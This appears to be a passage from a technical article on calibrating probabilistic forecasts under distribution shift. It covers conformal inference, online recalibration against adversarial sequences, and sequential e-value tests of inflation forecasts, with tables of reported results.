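Gibbs and Candès reply with a second result, about coverage at a single time instead of the long-run average. Here α*_t is the working rate that would give exactly the target coverage at time t. If α*_t changes little from one period to the next, coverage is close to the target at most times, and the best γ is the square root of twice the average change. The result assumes that a hidden Markov chain drives the changes and that nobody refits the model. The bound is also loose, since even in the most favourable case, with an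 average change of 0.0001 per period, it allows a typical gap of 12 percentage points between actual and target coverage.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) drops those assumptions, and its method doesn't require the size of the changes to be known in advance. If the distribution of scores is smooth enough, the paper bounds the squared distance between the working rate α_t and α*_t over short periods. This bound rules out a procedure that alternates between infinite and empty intervals, because its working rate would be far from α*_t every day.

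### Correcting the whole distribution online

Another approach is to require good scores as well as coverage. Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2023) extend the 2018 method to arbitrary sequences in *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret*, and aim for a CRPS almost as good as the original forecaster's. Infinite and empty intervals could not meet that standard unless the original forecasts were equally poor.

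The algorithm divides the range from 0 to 1 into M equal parts and runs a separate routine for each. Routine j estimates the probability that the next PIT value will be at or below j/M, which is one point on the recalibration map. To correct the forecast at y, the algorithm finds the part that contains P_t(y) and uses the latest estimate from that part's routine. After each outcome, it updates every routine j with whether the PIT value z_t was at or below j/M.

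A routine that reported the past frequency would reproduce the empirical map, which an adversary can defeat by making the event happen whenever the stated probability is below one half and preventing it otherwise. No deterministic rule stays calibrated against this adversary, so the routines choose at random between nearby values, and the adversary cannot know the choice in advance.

Deshpande and colleagues tested the algorithm with 20 levels on four datasets, which they fed to a Bayesian linear regression in small batches. The table gives the final calibration errors.

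| Dataset | Original | Running estimate of the 2018 map | Online, without randomisation | Online, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity to water fleas | 0.0081 | 0.0055 | 0.0058 | 0.0027 |
| Toxicity to minnows | 0.0111 | 0.0097 | 0.0084 | 0.0031 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.332 | 0.286 | 0.170 | 0.116 |
| Facebook comments | 0.251 | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.052 |

The randomised version had the lowest error on all four datasets. These are ordinary datasets delivered in sequence, so they do not test the algorithm against an adversary. A second experiment used the corrected forecasts to search for the minimum of a function, where each search step changes the data the model receives next. The search reached lower values with the corrected model on all four functions in the main table, but with five runs each, only one difference was large compared with its standard error.

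The theorem on the CRPS appears to be too general. If the cases are i.i.d., each routine's estimate settles close to Q(j/M), so the corrected forecasts approach those from a single map. In the earlier example of the large and small power plants, that map worsened the average CRPS, and more data would not fix this. The proof counts only cases in which a given outcome value falls within a routine's part of the range, but the algorithm trains each routine on every case. The argument holds if the forecasts differ only in location, because each routine's squared errors then have the same weight in the CRPS every day.

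### Faster learning and delayed outcomes

Protecting against an adversary can lead to larger calibration errors than necessary when the data are stable. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, study this problem for yes-or-no outcomes, the kind that each routine in the online algorithm predicts. They group the forecasts by stated probability, multiply the gap between stated and actual frequency in each group by its size, and add up the results. Over T forecasts, this total grows like T^(1/2) for i.i.d. outcomes, while the best explicit algorithms for arbitrary outcomes guarantee T^(2/3). Dagan and colleagues proved in 2025, without giving an algorithm, that slightly slower growth than T^(2/3) is possible against an adversary, but not slower than T^0.54.

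The method of Liu and colleagues adapts to the data with no advance information about how unstable they are. If the sequence consists of W stable stretches, the total error over T forecasts grows like the smaller of √(WT) and T^(2/3). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average error for 10,000 forecasts is 1 percentage point with no change and 2 points with three changes, compared with 4.6 points for the adversarial guarantee. Such a routine could in principle replace the ones in the online regression algorithm, where stable periods are probably much more common than adversaries.

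Online methods also need outcomes to arrive promptly. Gibbs and Candès assume that each outcome is known before the next forecast. But someone who forecasts inflation a year ahead every month issues twelve forecasts before learning the first outcome, and the errors may have changed again by then.

*Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) addresses the delay in observing outcomes for point forecasts. The method leaves the original model fixed and adds a correction multiplied by a gate s between 0 and 1, so s = 0 returns the original forecast. It monitors changes in the inputs, which are available immediately, and updates the correction only when outcomes arrive. It improved accuracy and stability for several kinds of neural network. The same gate could mix a recalibrated distribution with the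 original, much as the weights in the influenza study do.

### Detecting the change

A forecaster who notices that the errors have changed can refit the map or stop using it. Diebold and colleagues proposed in 1998 to monitor PIT values in real time with a cumulative sum. If the forecasts are correct, the PIT values are i.i.d. and uniform, so the distribution of the sum is known. An analyst can therefore calculate in advance a boundary that the sum would rarely cross, and treat a crossing as an alarm.

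The sum of z_t − ½ detects forecasts that are too high or too low, but not the overconfident forecaster, whose PIT values average ½. The sum of (z_t − ½)² detects overconfidence because these squared deviations are larger on average than for correct forecasts. After 20 days, this sum is expected to exceed its average under correct forecasts by nearly four standard deviations.

The boundary must allow for repeated checks. An analyst who applies an ordinary 5% test to the growing archive every day will eventually reject even a perfect forecaster. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, use a method that Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel published in 2023 to avoid this problem. For forecasts one period ahead, it works as follows:

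1. Fit a beta density q̂ to all the PIT values so far.
2. When the next outcome arrives, calculate q̂(z) for its PIT value. This number is called an e-value.
3. Multiply it by all the earlier e-values, and reject calibration if the product ever reaches 100.

If the forecasts are calibrated, each e-value has an expected value of 1 given the past, because a density integrates to 1. The product of the e-values then behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and plays a fair game, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Because this bound covers all times at once, the analyst can check the product every month and stop at any time.

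The e-value is also the factor by which a beta recalibration map would have multiplied the forecast density at the outcome. The logarithm of the product of the e-values is therefore the total log score a forecaster would have gained by recalibrating with a map refitted every period. The evidence against the original forecasts rises and falls with this gain.

### Inflation forecasts through two crises

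Grob and colleagues tested nine forecasting models on monthly inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, up to April 2025. They compared the sequential test with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the pooled PIT distribution and the uniform distribution. At the one-month horizon, the test periods contained 470 forecasts for the United States and 175 for the euro area. The table shows one-month-ahead forecasts from two models. The factor model summarises many economic series by a few common influences, and the random forest averages over past months that resemble the present.

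| Forecast | Highest product reported | Error | Pooled test, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, factor model | about 10⁴, in the 1990s | too wide, then too narrow | 0.97 |
| Euro area, factor model | about 10⁷, after late 2022 | too narrow | 0.82 |
| US, random forest | about 10¹⁴ | too wide | near 0 |
| Euro area, random forest | about 100, early in the period | too wide | 0.004 |

The pooled test missed the US factor model's miscalibration because errors in opposite directions cancelled. The sequential test detected that the forecasts were too wide in the 1990s, but its product fell in the early 2000s, when they had become too narrow. The beta density still described the earlier error, so new outcomes counted as evidence for calibration. A falling product can therefore mean that the error has reversed, and Grob and colleagues plot the fitted densities over time to check.

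Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast several economic series jointly, were overconfident at most horizons. In the United States, the evidence against them rose sharply during the financial crisis of 2008–2009, with products between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁶. In the euro area, one version crossed the rejection threshold at the three-month horizon by mid-2021, early in the inflation surge. For one-month forecasts, the pooled test rejected none of these models in either economy. A forecast of no change in inflation was often better calibrated.

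The sequential test is weaker for longer horizons, where neighbouring forecasts overlap. Grob and colleagues split the 12-month forecasts into twelve separate series, each with one forecast a year, and average the products. Even the US data then provide only about 39 forecasts per series, and the test uses the first ten only to fit the density. The threshold for a 1% test also rises from 100 to about 675. For the US no-change forecast at long horizons, the pooled test gave p-values of 0.001 to 0.005, while the sequential test found little evidence of miscalibration. The pooled result is hard to interpret because that test assumes independent PIT values.

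To check whether a recalibration map still works, the forecaster should apply the test to the corrected PIT values, Q̂(z_t). Discarding the earlier archive after an alarm removes the outdated errors but leaves few cases for fitting a new map. With 20 new PIT values, the 95% error band has a half-width of 0.30, so an unrecalibrated forecast, or a mixture that gives it most of the weight, may be safer until more outcomes arrive.
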